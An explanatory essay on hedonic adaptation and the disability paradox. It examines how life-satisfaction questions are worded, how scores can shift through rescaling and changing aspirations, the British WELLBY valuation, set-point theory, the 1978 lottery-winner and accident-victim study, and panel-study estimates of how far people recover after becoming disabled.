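# Hedonic adaptation and the disability paradox: what they show about measures of subjective welfare

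## What a life-satisfaction score is

A life-satisfaction score is the number, usually from 0 to 10, that a person gives when asked how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. Suppose a man who lost the use of his legs in an accident some years ago answers 7, while a neighbour who has never used a wheelchair guesses that someone in his position would answer 3. Such a gap is a common finding. Disabled people rate their own lives somewhat below the population average, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), but nowhere near as low as many non-disabled people assume.

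Health researchers call this gap the disability paradox. One explanation is hedonic adaptation, in which the effect of a lasting change in circumstances on how a person feels fades with time. The neighbour does not foresee this fading. Another is that the man's life may really have improved since the accident, as he found work he could do and a flat he could move around in. He may also have lowered his aspirations, the standard by which he judges whether his life is good enough. He may feel a good deal worse than he used to and now mean something different by "7". Or something about the interview may have pushed his answer up. The neighbour is badly wrong about his life if some of these explanations hold, but closer to the truth than his answer suggests if others do.

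### The wording

Statistical offices now mostly follow the question wording in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of a manual the OECD writes for them. Interviewers explain that 0 means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied", then ask: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks almost the same question but ends it with "your life nowadays".

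The OECD uses the phrase "these days" in its life-satisfaction question because it names no particular period. It wants respondents to give a considered judgement of their lives, not report their current mood. It also advises survey designers to put the question near the start and not straight after items on health or household finances, which could influence the answer. A health survey that asks a paralysed man about his legs just before asking how satisfied he is with his life goes against this advice.

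An older question, the Cantril ladder, is named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who used it in American interviews in 1959. The Gallup World Poll, from which the *World Happiness Report* draws its country rankings, still uses a version of it. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reprints the original. Respondents look at a picture of a ladder, with "the best possible life for you" at the top and "the worst possible life for you" at the bottom, and point to the rung where they "personally stand at the present time".

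The phrase "for you" can be read in two ways, and the meaning of a score depends on which one the respondent uses. The man in the wheelchair might take the best possible life for him to be the best one open to somebody who cannot walk, in which case a 7 means he is doing well within a narrower range. If he takes it to be the life he would have led without the accident, a 7 is a much stronger claim. The economist Angus Deaton, whom Prati and Senik quote, saw the same difficulty with whole countries, because the best possible life is a standard that rises as people get richer. The OECD question removes the explicit comparison by not mentioning best and worst lives, but a respondent still has to decide what complete satisfaction would require.

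### Satisfaction, feeling and purpose

People can be satisfied with lives that contain many bad days, so it matters which question a study used. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective well-being into three parts. *Life evaluation* is a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it, and its main measure is the 0-to-10 satisfaction question. *Affect* means feelings and emotional states, usually at or near a particular moment. *Eudaimonia*, a word from Greek ethics, is the sense that one is living well. It includes the feeling that what one does has meaning, that one is competent, and that one is free to direct one's own life.

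To measure affect, interviewers ask how much of yesterday a person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). Because yesterday may have been unusual for any one respondent, the OECD recommends surveying at least 2,000 people for these questions, and ideally 5,000, so that unusual days average out. To measure eudaimonia, interviewers ask to what extent people feel the things they do in their lives are worthwhile. The OECD wants interviewers to make sure respondents don't think they are being asked whether life is worth living.

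In 2025 the OECD replaced the questions about yesterday's feelings in its shortest recommended set with one about pain over the past seven days, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. This change is useful for studying disability. A wheelchair user could rate his satisfaction at 7, how worthwhile his activities are at 8 and his pain at 6 without contradicting himself. A researcher who had collected only the pain score would describe his welfare differently from one who had collected only the satisfaction score.

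Some researchers average satisfaction and feelings into one index. The Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), an article on a psychology website, argues against this because the two come from different philosophical traditions. Asking about satisfaction lets people judge their lives by their own criteria, whereas adding up pleasant and unpleasant feelings judges everyone by the hedonist criterion that a good life is one that feels good, whether or not they accept it.

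### The score and the theory

None of these questions defines well-being. Philosophers use the word *welfare*, or *well-being*, for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Psychologists usually use *well-being* for a state of mind, such as good mood or satisfaction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the two senses are confused, a survey result can seem to have settled a philosophical question. Official documents also differ in how they use the term. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, opened its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) by stating that "wellbeing is about how people feel", which comes close to equating well-being with a state of mind. The OECD treats subjective well-being as one component of well-being, alongside income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections.

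Philosophers have long disagreed about what welfare is. On a subjective theory, something is good for a person only if they want it, like it, or approve of the life that contains it. On an objective list theory, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not they want them. If the man in the wheelchair is wholeheartedly content, a subjective theorist has a strong reason to think his life is going well. An objective list theorist would also need to know whether his life contains the things on the list.

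A theory of what welfare is does not settle how well satisfaction scores measure it. Someone who thinks that welfare consists of things like friendship and knowledge can still use the scores as rough evidence, because people with friends and interesting work tend to be more satisfied. Someone who thinks that welfare is satisfaction with one's life can still think that a single question with eleven possible answers measures it badly. So high scores among disabled people do not by themselves favour either theory, and a flaw in the scores would not refute either.

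### From circumstances to a number

A person's latent satisfaction, meaning how satisfied they actually are, depends on their aspirations and on circumstances such as their body, their income, their friends and the step at the entrance to their building. Nobody else can observe it. To give a life-satisfaction score, the person converts it into a number by their own rule, which economists call the reporting function. They then tell an interviewer the number on a particular day, after particular questions.

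A change at any link can change the score. If the council removes the step, his circumstances improve and he may well become more satisfied. If he stops comparing himself with the runner he used to be, his latent satisfaction rises though his circumstances stay the same. In rescaling, his score changes though he feels exactly the same. For example, if a year on a spinal ward has taught him how bad a life can get, he may now reserve the low numbers for lives much worse than his, and report 7 where he would once have reported 5. Changes can also cancel out, so a steady score does not prove that nothing has changed.

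The reporting function needs attention because the scale has no unit. Prati and Senik contrast it with metres and kilograms. A person who reports their height gives a known quantity, whereas a person who reports 7 is placing themselves within the range of lives they have in mind. They describe a 1988 experiment in which the economist Bernard van Praag and his colleagues asked people to attach ages to the labels "young", "somewhat young", "middle-aged", "somewhat old" and "old". The subjects spontaneously divided the longest life expectancy of the time into five equal bands of 15 years. If people came to think of a full life as 100 years, the same habit would give bands of 20 years, and some people would move from "old" to "somewhat old" although their age had not changed.

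The same thing may happen with satisfaction. Prati and Senik cite a study by Stillman and colleagues (2015) that compared winners and losers of New Zealand's migration lottery. The winners' real incomes rose significantly, and they ranked their position as higher than it had been before they moved, yet they did not report higher well-being scores. Stillman and colleagues attribute this to rescaling, meaning that the migrants became happier but also graded more strictly. An advocate of adaptation could reply that the migrants' aspirations had risen with their incomes, so they really were no more satisfied than before. In the reverse case, a man who has lost the use of his legs may have become either easier to please or a more lenient grader.

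The scores still carry information about something that leads people to act. Studies that the OECD cites have found that people dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and people dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. It is harder to know whether the same score means the same thing from two people, or from one person before and after an accident.

### What a panel study adds

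Most surveys question each person once. Suppose one of them finds that people with paraplegia average 6.5 and everybody else averages 7.5. Paraplegia may lower a person's score by one point. But the people who had accidents may already have been at 6.5, because they had dangerous and badly paid jobs. Or the newly injured may be at 4 and the long-injured at 7, so that the average combines a large drop with a later recovery. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a single round of interviews.

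A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over years, so it can track how a person's score changes. Britain has had one with questions on well-being since 1991, and Germany and Australia also run large panels. When respondents become disabled between interviews, researchers already have their earlier scores and can see whether the scores fell, how far, and whether they recovered. Subtracting a respondent's earlier score from the later one also removes the effect of personal habits, such as never giving anything a 10, as long as the respondent keeps the habit.

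Comparing a person's scores before and after an accident doesn't work if the accident changed how he uses the scale. If his score recovers from 4 to 7, he may feel better or he may have begun to grade more leniently, and the scores in a panel study look the same either way. Prati and Senik call the two accounts observationally equivalent and write that no study has yet separated them definitively. Asking people how satisfied they were a year ago, as the OECD suggests where a survey has room, doesn't help much by itself, because people may remember the past correctly and still score it on the scale they use today. Researchers have used the difference between the remembered score and the one given at the time as a clue to how far the scale has moved.

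### Official uses

The ambiguity in these scores matters beyond psychology because governments use them too. By 2023, 89% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction in their official statistics, and more than 80% did so every year (OECD, 2025). It is less clear how many have built it into a national framework for tracking well-being. Prati and Senik, citing a 2023 OECD working paper, say that 85% of OECD countries with such a framework include life satisfaction in it. The OECD, citing the same paper, counts 20 national initiatives out of 27, or 74%, that include any subjective measure. These figures can hardly both be right for the same set of countries, since life satisfaction is a subjective measure and cannot be more common than subjective measures as a whole. The OECD's figure is safer because the OECD states its numerator and denominator.

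Britain goes furthest in putting a monetary value on the answers. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, includes a method called wellbeing valuation. Analysts measure how life satisfaction varies with things like unemployment or green space, holding other factors equal, and use the result to estimate what a policy would do. They don't ask people how much a job or a park has done for them. The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing year, which is a change of one point on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year.

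The 2021 guidance recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to *Measuring life satisfaction*, a page by the housing charity HACT. That guidance still stands. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether she would update it, Rachel Reeves, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced no revision and replied that the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing", according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The Treasury amended the Green Book in October 2026, but only its approach to discounting. In the same month, the World Wellbeing Movement, a campaign group, complained in *Wellbeing and the Budget* that departments use the guidance in a "limited and inconsistent way".

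The meaning of a 7 can greatly change the estimated value of preventing an injury. Suppose people like the man in the wheelchair, but without the injury, average 7.5, and a safety measure would spare one person ten years of paralysis. This rough calculation leaves out discounting and all costs and benefits other than satisfaction. If his 7 is right, the measure saves half a point a year, or 5 WELLBYs, worth £65,000. If the neighbour's 3 is right, it saves 45 WELLBYs, worth £585,000. If he now grades more leniently, and would have called his present life a 5 before the accident, the figure is £325,000. Wellbeing valuation would give the lowest of these figures, because the Treasury wants its values based on people's past experience, not on predictions.

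## Hedonic adaptation and the set-point theory

For decades, psychologists usually explained scores like the wheelchair user's 7 by saying that people get used to almost anything. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), the standard review, adds a condition that later writers often drop. Adaptation is clear only when a person's response weakens while the circumstances stay the same. A person who moves somewhere hot and no longer minds the heat may have adapted, or may have bought an air conditioner and stopped going out at midday.

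### Ways of getting used to something

The simplest mechanism is habituation, in which a response weakens as its cause continues. A person in a room with a foul smell soon stops noticing it. Habituation can leave people in very different states, as Frederick and Loewenstein show with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. When he arrives, he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. If his neutral point then shifts, so that seven feet feels normal, he is happier and also cares more than he did about getting the extra two feet. If he instead becomes desensitised, as a fisherman's hands do when they grow calluses, he suffers less, but the extra two feet mean even less to him than when he arrived. Both versions of the man might give the same score on a 0-to-10 scale, though only the first would care enough to ask for the bigger cell.

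People also compare the present with the past, which can slow a recovery as well as help it. Life in a wheelchair looks worse compared with memories of playing tennis and better compared with memories of the first weeks in hospital. The psychologist Allen Parducci, whom Frederick and Loewenstein cite, read the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth when they fled the 1917 revolution. The émigrés seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing what they had with what they had lost.

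Aspirations can come from comparison with other people rather than from a person's own past. A man who wants to earn as much as his neighbour can fall further behind that goal every year, however used he is to his own salary. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on the Replication Index website, distinguishes changing aspirations from habituation. Habituation should matter most where novelty produces the feeling, as with a new house, and aspirations should matter most where people compare themselves with others, as with income.

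The distinction affects what a satisfaction score means. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger, who argue that people whose aspirations adjust to what they normally experience may report no more satisfaction after their lives improve, "even if they were experiencing higher utility than previously". By the same reasoning, a paralysed man whose standards have fallen could report his old level of satisfaction while his days still felt worse than they used to.

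People also acquire new skills and goals. Pushing a wheelchair builds upper-body muscle, which makes the chair easier to handle, and someone who replaces tennis with Scrabble loses less by being unable to walk. Frederick and Loewenstein count this as adaptation, although it fits poorly with their own condition that circumstances stay the same, since a person who has grown stronger and taken up a new hobby is in different circumstances. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a philosophical paper that draws on studies of disability, argues more broadly that social scientists have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses and have neglected judgement, coping strategies and a person's surroundings.

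In 1988, Peter Warr and two fellow psychologists distinguished resigned from constructive adaptation, as Frederick and Loewenstein report in a note. Resigned adaptation means passively accepting one's condition or lowering one's aspirations. Constructive adaptation means working to reduce the loss or adopting different goals that are just as ambitious. Both can raise a person's welfare score by the same amount, but most people would rather see a friend adapt constructively.

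### The aspiration model

Economists often reduce these processes to a subtraction. On the account that the economist Easterlin (2003), in *Explaining happiness*, proposes, people's happiness depends on the shortfall between what they aspire to and what they have attained in each area of life, and on how much each area matters to them. With a single area, the model is

S = k + (C − A)

where S is latent satisfaction, C is circumstances, A is aspirations, and k is how satisfied a person is when their circumstances exactly match their aspirations. Suppose that all of these run from 0 to 10 and that k is 7.5 for the man in the wheelchair. The figures are invented.

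| Stage | Circumstances (C) | Aspirations (A) | Satisfaction (7.5 + C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Just after it | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Later, if he has rebuilt his life | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Later, if only his standards have changed | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |

He is equally satisfied in the last two rows, and he is not exaggerating in either. But in one he has work, friends and a flat he can get around, and in the other he lacks these things and has stopped expecting them.

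How fast would aspirations fall? If they depend only on a person's own past, economists and psychologists often use a rule that Frederick and Loewenstein set out, building on the work of the psychologist Harry Helson in the 1940s. In the notation used here it is

Aₜ = a·Cₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·Aₜ₋₁

so that today's standard is a weighted average of yesterday's circumstances and yesterday's standard. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. Frederick and Loewenstein take a to be 0.5 and imagine someone whose daily count of something good, such as encyclopedias sold, runs 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5, 5 from Monday to Sunday. The standard starts at 3 and then moves to 3, 4, 8, 6, 5.5 and 5.25. Selling five is a pleasure on Tuesday, when the standard is 3, and a disappointment on Friday, when it is 6. By Sunday the same five sales are almost neutral.

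If the rule is applied once a year, the man's standard drops from 8 to 6, 5 and then 4.5 while his circumstances stay at 4. His satisfaction rises from 3.5 to 5.5, 6.5 and then 7, and keeps climbing towards 7.5 because the gap between his standard and his circumstances halves every year. Any value of a above 0 eventually closes the gap, so a researcher who uses this rule has already assumed complete adaptation.

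Frederick and Loewenstein recognize this problem and suggest adding a constant for experiences that are good or bad in themselves, because an average pizza is still pleasant. Severe pain would be an obvious example of a bad one. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues that standards are learned and can change, but that happiness also depends on feelings, which depend partly on innate needs that do not adjust to every condition.

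Easterlin's evidence suggests that aspirations follow circumstances in some areas of life and lag behind in others. He used American surveys from 1978 and 1994 that showed people a list of 24 items and asked which were part of the good life for them personally, and then which they had. Ten of the items were expensive consumer goods, such as a car, a swimming pool or a vacation home. People aged 18 to 29 in 1978 owned 1.7 of these on average and wanted 4.4. In 1994 the same generation owned 3.1 and wanted 5.6, so the shortfall had barely changed.

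Easterlin concludes that aspirations adjust much less for marriage than for goods. In 1994, 62% of widowed people aged 45 and over still counted a happy marriage as part of the good life, as did 55% of the divorced or separated and 43% of those who had never married. His conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for goods because the marriage figures come from a single year. Three-quarters or more of all respondents wanted a happy marriage, so some of those without one may already have lowered their hopes. Ticking an item on a list is also not quite the same as judging one's own life by it. Easterlin had no data on aspirations for health, the area that matters most for the man in the wheelchair, and only suspected that people go on wanting good health as their own gets worse.

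### From the treadmill to the set point

Helson had studied perception, asking for instance why the same weight feels heavy after light ones and light after heavy ones. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended the idea to whole lives and called it the hedonic treadmill. People strive for things they expect to make them happier, get used to them, and start again. Brickman and Campbell wrote that pleasure is "by its very nature transient" (quoted in Luhmann and Intelisano's 2018 handbook chapter on the subject). The only way off the treadmill they offered was to give up evaluative judgements altogether.

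According to the original theory, people return to a neutral state, neither happy nor unhappy. Diener, Lucas and Scollon show in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006) that this was a mistake. In one review, about three-quarters of the samples reported more pleasant than unpleasant feeling, and in a survey of many countries, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. If people return to a baseline, it is usually a positive one. In the aspiration model, k lies well above the middle of the scale for most people.

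The set-point theory allows k to vary from person to person and links it to genes. The study most often cited for it is Lykken and Tellegen's *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996). They gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins. Social status, education, family income, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variation in scores, while genetic differences were associated with 44% to 52% of it. They also estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being, the part that persists over years, approaches 80%.

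They reached the higher figure by retesting some of the twins after 4.5 and 10 years. Here is a rough version of the reasoning, with invented names and round numbers. Suppose Anna's score today correlates at 0.5 with her own score from ten years ago, and at 0.4 with her identical twin Beth's score from ten years ago. Beth's old score then predicts Anna's present happiness four-fifths as well as Anna's own old score does. So about 80% of whatever has lasted in Anna seems to come from something she shares with Beth, which could be their genes or their childhood. To tell which, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share a childhood but only about half of the genes that vary.

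These results support much weaker conclusions about any single misfortune than people have drawn from them. Suppose that one person in a thousand is paralysed, that paralysis permanently lowers satisfaction by two points, and that scores across the population have a standard deviation of two points. Paralysis would then account for about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in scores, because so few people have it. A misfortune can therefore explain very little of the variation and still have a large, permanent effect on the people who suffer it. Heritability also describes a population under the conditions in which it lives, and those conditions can change.

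It helps to keep apart the claims that often travel together under the name of adaptation.

*Some adaptation* is the claim that part of an event's effect fades. The man's score falls from 7.5 to 3.5, then rises to, say, 5.5.

*Complete adaptation* is the claim that all of it fades. He gets back to 7.5 although he still cannot walk.

To say that he returned to an *inborn* level is also to say that his genes fixed that level at 7.5. But he could return fully to a level that his upbringing or friendships had produced, and he could have a strongly inherited temperament and still never recover from the accident.

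Easterlin argues that the dispute with set-point theorists is about whether adaptation is complete, since hardly anyone denies that some takes place. He points out that if everyone returns to a fixed level of well-being, no public policy can raise it for long, and individuals can do little to raise their own.

Later summaries often blur these differences. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* describes the 1971 treadmill as a set-point theory with a genetic basis and, a few sentences later, as a theory of return to neutrality. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* attributes to Lykken and Tellegen the view that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable, though their study of twins' scores could not have established this. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* describes the psychologist Robert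 Cummins's version, in which a mechanism keeps people's happiness near 7.5 out of 10, much as the body keeps its temperature near 36 degrees. Bad enough conditions can overwhelm the mechanism and lower happiness, but once conditions are tolerable, further improvements do not raise it. On this theory, the man might never recover if his circumstances stayed bad enough.

Diener and colleagues want to keep the theory but revise it. Besides putting baselines above neutral, they accept that baselines can differ between people and between kinds of well-being, that they can change over time, and that some people adapt more than others. Headey (2013), in *Set-Point Theory May Now Need Replacing*, doubts that revision is enough. The psychologist Richard Lucas writes in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007) that inborn factors matter and some adaptation occurs, but that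 large panel studies also link disability, unemployment, divorce and widowhood to lasting changes.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Many psychologists learned about adaptation from one small study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1,000,000 in a state lottery, 22 controls who had not won, and 29 people left paraplegic or quadriplegic by accidents. The winners had won between a month and a year and a half earlier, and the victims had been injured between a month and a year earlier. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how happy they were now, how happy they had been earlier (before the win or accident, for those two groups), and how happy they expected to be in a couple of years. They also rated how pleasant they found ordinary activities such as eating breakfast or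 reading a magazine.

| Average rating, 0 to 5 | Past | Present | Expected future | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners (22) | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday activities. Brickman and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that the thrill of winning would make ordinary pleasures seem dull by contrast and that winners would get used to the new pleasures their money bought.

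However, the sample was too small to show that winning makes no difference. Diener and colleagues calculate that the 0.86-point gap between the controls and the recently paralysed accident victims is about 0.75 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. If the winners' answers varied that much, the true difference between winners and controls could plausibly be anywhere from half a point in the controls' favour to 0.9 points in the winners' favour. The top of that range is about as big as the gap between the controls and the accident victims.

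Winners might also differ from other people in ways unrelated to winning, since not everyone buys lottery tickets. And an interview that dwells on a lottery win might itself affect the answers. Brickman and colleagues checked both possibilities in a second study, which compared ticket buyers with non-buyers and randomly assigned respondents to an interview that did or did not draw attention to the lottery. Neither factor explained the results of the first study, which makes the findings on the winners more credible.

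The researchers had already interviewed the accident victims for an earlier project on how victims of severe accidents cope and whom they blame, and they did not randomly assign any of them to an interview that left the accident out. The victims were also considerably younger than the winners and the controls, and many of the people the researchers approached for those two groups declined to take part. So the groups differed in more than what had happened to them.

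The study also has a simpler limitation as evidence about adaptation to paralysis. The researchers interviewed each victim only once, within a year of the injury, so they could compare the score of 2.96 only with the victims' own memories of how happy they had been. The victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, much higher than the controls rated theirs (3.32). Taken at face value, the victims' ratings imply a loss of about a point and a half. Brickman and colleagues thought that the victims were idealising their past, and that this did not make them happier in the present.

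Easterlin's work suggests another reading. He found that people whose material aspirations have risen underrate how happy they were five years earlier, because they judge the past by their current, higher standards. Someone whose standards had fallen after an accident would make the opposite mistake and overrate their past happiness. A similar shift in how accident victims use the rating scale would also raise the recalled score. They may also have been unusually happy before their accidents.

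### How the finding changed in the retelling

In the main comparison of the 1978 paper, which Easterlin quotes, the accident victims "rated themselves significantly less happy" than the controls. The paper also contains the remark that they "did not appear nearly as unhappy as might have been expected". Both statements can be true, but the second compares the victims with an expectation that nobody had measured. Such a surprise shows that people are bad at predicting how others feel after a disaster, not that the disaster's effect has faded.

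The remark about expectations is the part of the paper that people remembered. The abstract probably contributed to this, because it doesn't mention that the victims were less happy than the controls, only that idealising the past "did not help their present happiness". According to *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, Ed Diener wrote in an influential 1984 review that quadriplegics were "no less happy" than controls. In 2006 Diener was the lead author of *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, which corrects this claim and says that most psychologists would consider the gap large.

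Inaccurate accounts of the study of lottery winners and accident victims still circulate, despite having been corrected. The sustainability think tank Hot or Cool reports that all the groups had similar, moderate levels of life satisfaction. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions*, an article in a medical journal, describes the accident victims as people who had a limb amputated, and cites the study first among its evidence that changes in happiness usually disappear completely within months or a year. Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) are more careful, but they still write that the findings suggest winners may fall back to their earlier emotional baseline over time. The study could not have observed this, because it did not follow anyone over time.

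The midpoint of the scale also causes confusion. An average of 2.96 is above the middle of a scale from 0 to 5, and Frederick and Loewenstein note that people have widely read it as proof of remarkable adaptation. They doubt this reading because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which makes the gap between 3.82 and 2.96 bigger than it looks. In a note, they call the paper's evidence "not overwhelming". Diener and colleagues object more generally that most people in bad circumstances report scores above neutral. Such a score does not show that someone has recovered, because they may have started much higher.

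Better evidence comes from several reviews cited by Diener and colleagues, which found that people with spinal cord injuries were less happy than the general population by a moderate to large margin. Many of the reviewed studies had appeared in rehabilitation journals, and psychologists writing about adaptation rarely cited them.

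## What long-running surveys show about adaptation

The 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims relied on people's memories of how happy they used to be. By the mid-2000s, the German panel survey had about twenty years of life-satisfaction scores and the British one nearly ten, enough to compare people's answers from before and after they lost a job, a spouse or their health.

### Measuring a recovery

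Researchers usually express adaptation as the share of the initial fall that people later recover:

degree of adaptation = (later score − score at the event) ÷ (earlier score − score at the event)

*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) follows 61 people in the British panel who became too disabled to work and had answered in at least five consecutive years. The panel measures life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, these people scored about 4.8 in each of the two years before they first reported the disability, 3.7 in the year they reported it, and 4.1 two years after that. They lost 1.1 points and regained 0.4, so the degree of adaptation is 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 36%. It would be 0% if they had stayed at 3.7 and 100% if they had returned to 4.8.

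The result depends heavily on the baseline. People without a disability averaged 5.28 in this panel, so the 61 were already less satisfied than average before they became disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee say this is because disability is more common among disadvantaged people and because health sometimes worsens slowly beforehand. If the 61 had always been at 4.8 because their lives were hard, 4.8 is the right baseline. But if they had been at 5.3 until their health began to fail, illness lowered their satisfaction by 1.6 points, and they had regained only a quarter of that.

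Averages from so few people are also unreliable, so researchers prefer to fit a statistical model to everyone in the panel, allowing for things like age and income. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) set out a method that several later studies of disability copied. It estimates how far a person's score is from their usual score, separately for the first year after an event, the second year, and so on up to five years or more. A shrinking gap is a sign of adaptation. The method also estimates the gap in the years before the event, because people often see a divorce or a redundancy coming.

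"Complete adaptation" usually means that the remaining gap is not statistically different from zero. This is a weaker finding than full recovery, because few people remain in a survey five years after a misfortune, and in a small sample even a sizeable loss can fail to reach statistical significance.

### Becoming disabled

In the best-known study of disability, published in 2007, Richard Lucas followed 679 Germans for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and then recovered little. Given the spread of answers that Clark and colleagues report for working-age Germans, those falls would be about 0.7 to 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

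Severity made a large difference. Germans in the panel report whether they have an official disability certificate and the percentage it states. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller 2023), a philosopher's review of the research, reports that wellbeing fell only slightly for people certified at about 25%, but fell a long way for those with moderate or severe disabilities and had not improved five years later. Lost work and income explained only a small part of the drop. After Lucas adjusted for both, disabled people were still half a standard deviation below their own baseline.

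Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two panels and reached a different conclusion. They counted Britons as disabled if they were too sick or disabled to work. They classed them as "moderately" disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and as "severely" disabled if they were unable to do at least one of these. They estimated that people recover about half of the initial loss after moderate disability and about a third after severe disability, with similar results in the German data.

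The economist Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez, also using German data, found still more recovery. In *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (2011), he concluded that men aged 21 to 58 who become disabled eventually return to the satisfaction of men who never did. In *Longitudinal Analysis of the Domains of Satisfaction Before and After Disability* (2012), he found complete recovery five years after onset.

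So three sets of estimates, from overlapping data, put the recovery at almost nothing, a third to a half, and everything.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the explanation is statistical. Oswald and Powdthavee fitted both a fixed-effects and a random-effects model to the same British survey answers. A fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves in other years. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, which is valid only if people who become disabled started out as satisfied as those who do not. The losses below are in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

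| Model and group | Loss when newly disabled | Loss after three earlier years of disability | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects, severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |
| Fixed effects, moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | 52% |
| Fixed effects, severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | 32% |

The two models differ most in what they imply about people whose disability has ended. In the random-effects model, someone who was disabled for the past three years but isn't now scores about 0.65 points below other people. In the fixed-effects model the figure is 0.06. Most of the 0.65 must therefore come from other differences between people who spend years disabled and everyone else. They may be poorer, for example, or have been ill for longer. A random-effects model attributes the resulting gap to long-term disability, so its estimates don't show the recovery.

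Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that Lucas found so little adaptation for the same reason, since his methods resemble random effects, though they are not certain. Studies of divorce are similarly split. Lucas, using his usual methods, found partial adaptation in Germany, whereas Oswald and another co-author found that Britons ended up more satisfied than before they divorced.

Fixed effects suit this question better, because disadvantaged people are more likely to become disabled. But they do not solve the baseline problem. Lucas's German subjects had answered for an average of seven years before they became disabled, while Oswald and Powdthavee had only seven years of British answers in total. If somebody's health had been failing for five years before they stopped work, Lucas was more likely to have a record of how satisfied they were when well.

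The percentages can also distract from the size of the remaining loss. In the table, people with severe disabilities recover a third of their loss in one model and none of it in the other. But the models also differ on the size of the initial loss, and their estimates of the loss remaining after three years are 0.41 and 1.06 points. On either estimate, people with severe disabilities were still less satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

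The samples differ as well. Hiller points out that the 2012 study by Pagán-Rodríguez counted men as disabled if they reported poor health two years in a row, and that 63% of the "disabled" men entered the sample this way. After the first year, the men did not have to stay disabled to remain in the sample. A man who had a serious illness at 40 and was well again at 45 would count as having adapted to disability, although he had simply recovered. Ta (2019), in *Adaptation To Disability*, describes the 2011 study differently, saying it found full adaptation among men who had remained disabled for six years or more. If that is right, temporary illness cannot explain all of his result.

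Pagán-Rodríguez found that the men's satisfaction with leisure, income and housing recovered fully, but their satisfaction with their health recovered only partly. Either health had come to matter less to their overall judgement of their lives, or other parts of their lives had improved enough to make up for it.

*The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well being* finds, using Australian data, that people recover completely from a disability they report for only one period, but recover little from a chronic and severe one, even after ten years. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) also distinguishes passing from persistent disability, in a study of more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have trouble with everyday activities such as washing or dressing. Their life satisfaction and two other measures of well-being worsened substantially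 when the trouble began.

Age may explain another part of the disagreement. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) objects that many of the people who became disabled in Lucas's panels were old, and that their disability may have been one stage of a decline that ended in death. People whose health gets worse every year would not be expected to return to their previous level of well-being, so their failure to do so is little evidence of how a 30-year-old adjusts to a stable injury. The other samples fit this objection, since Pagán-Rodríguez stopped at age 58 and Oswald and Powdthavee's definition left out people who described themselves as retired.

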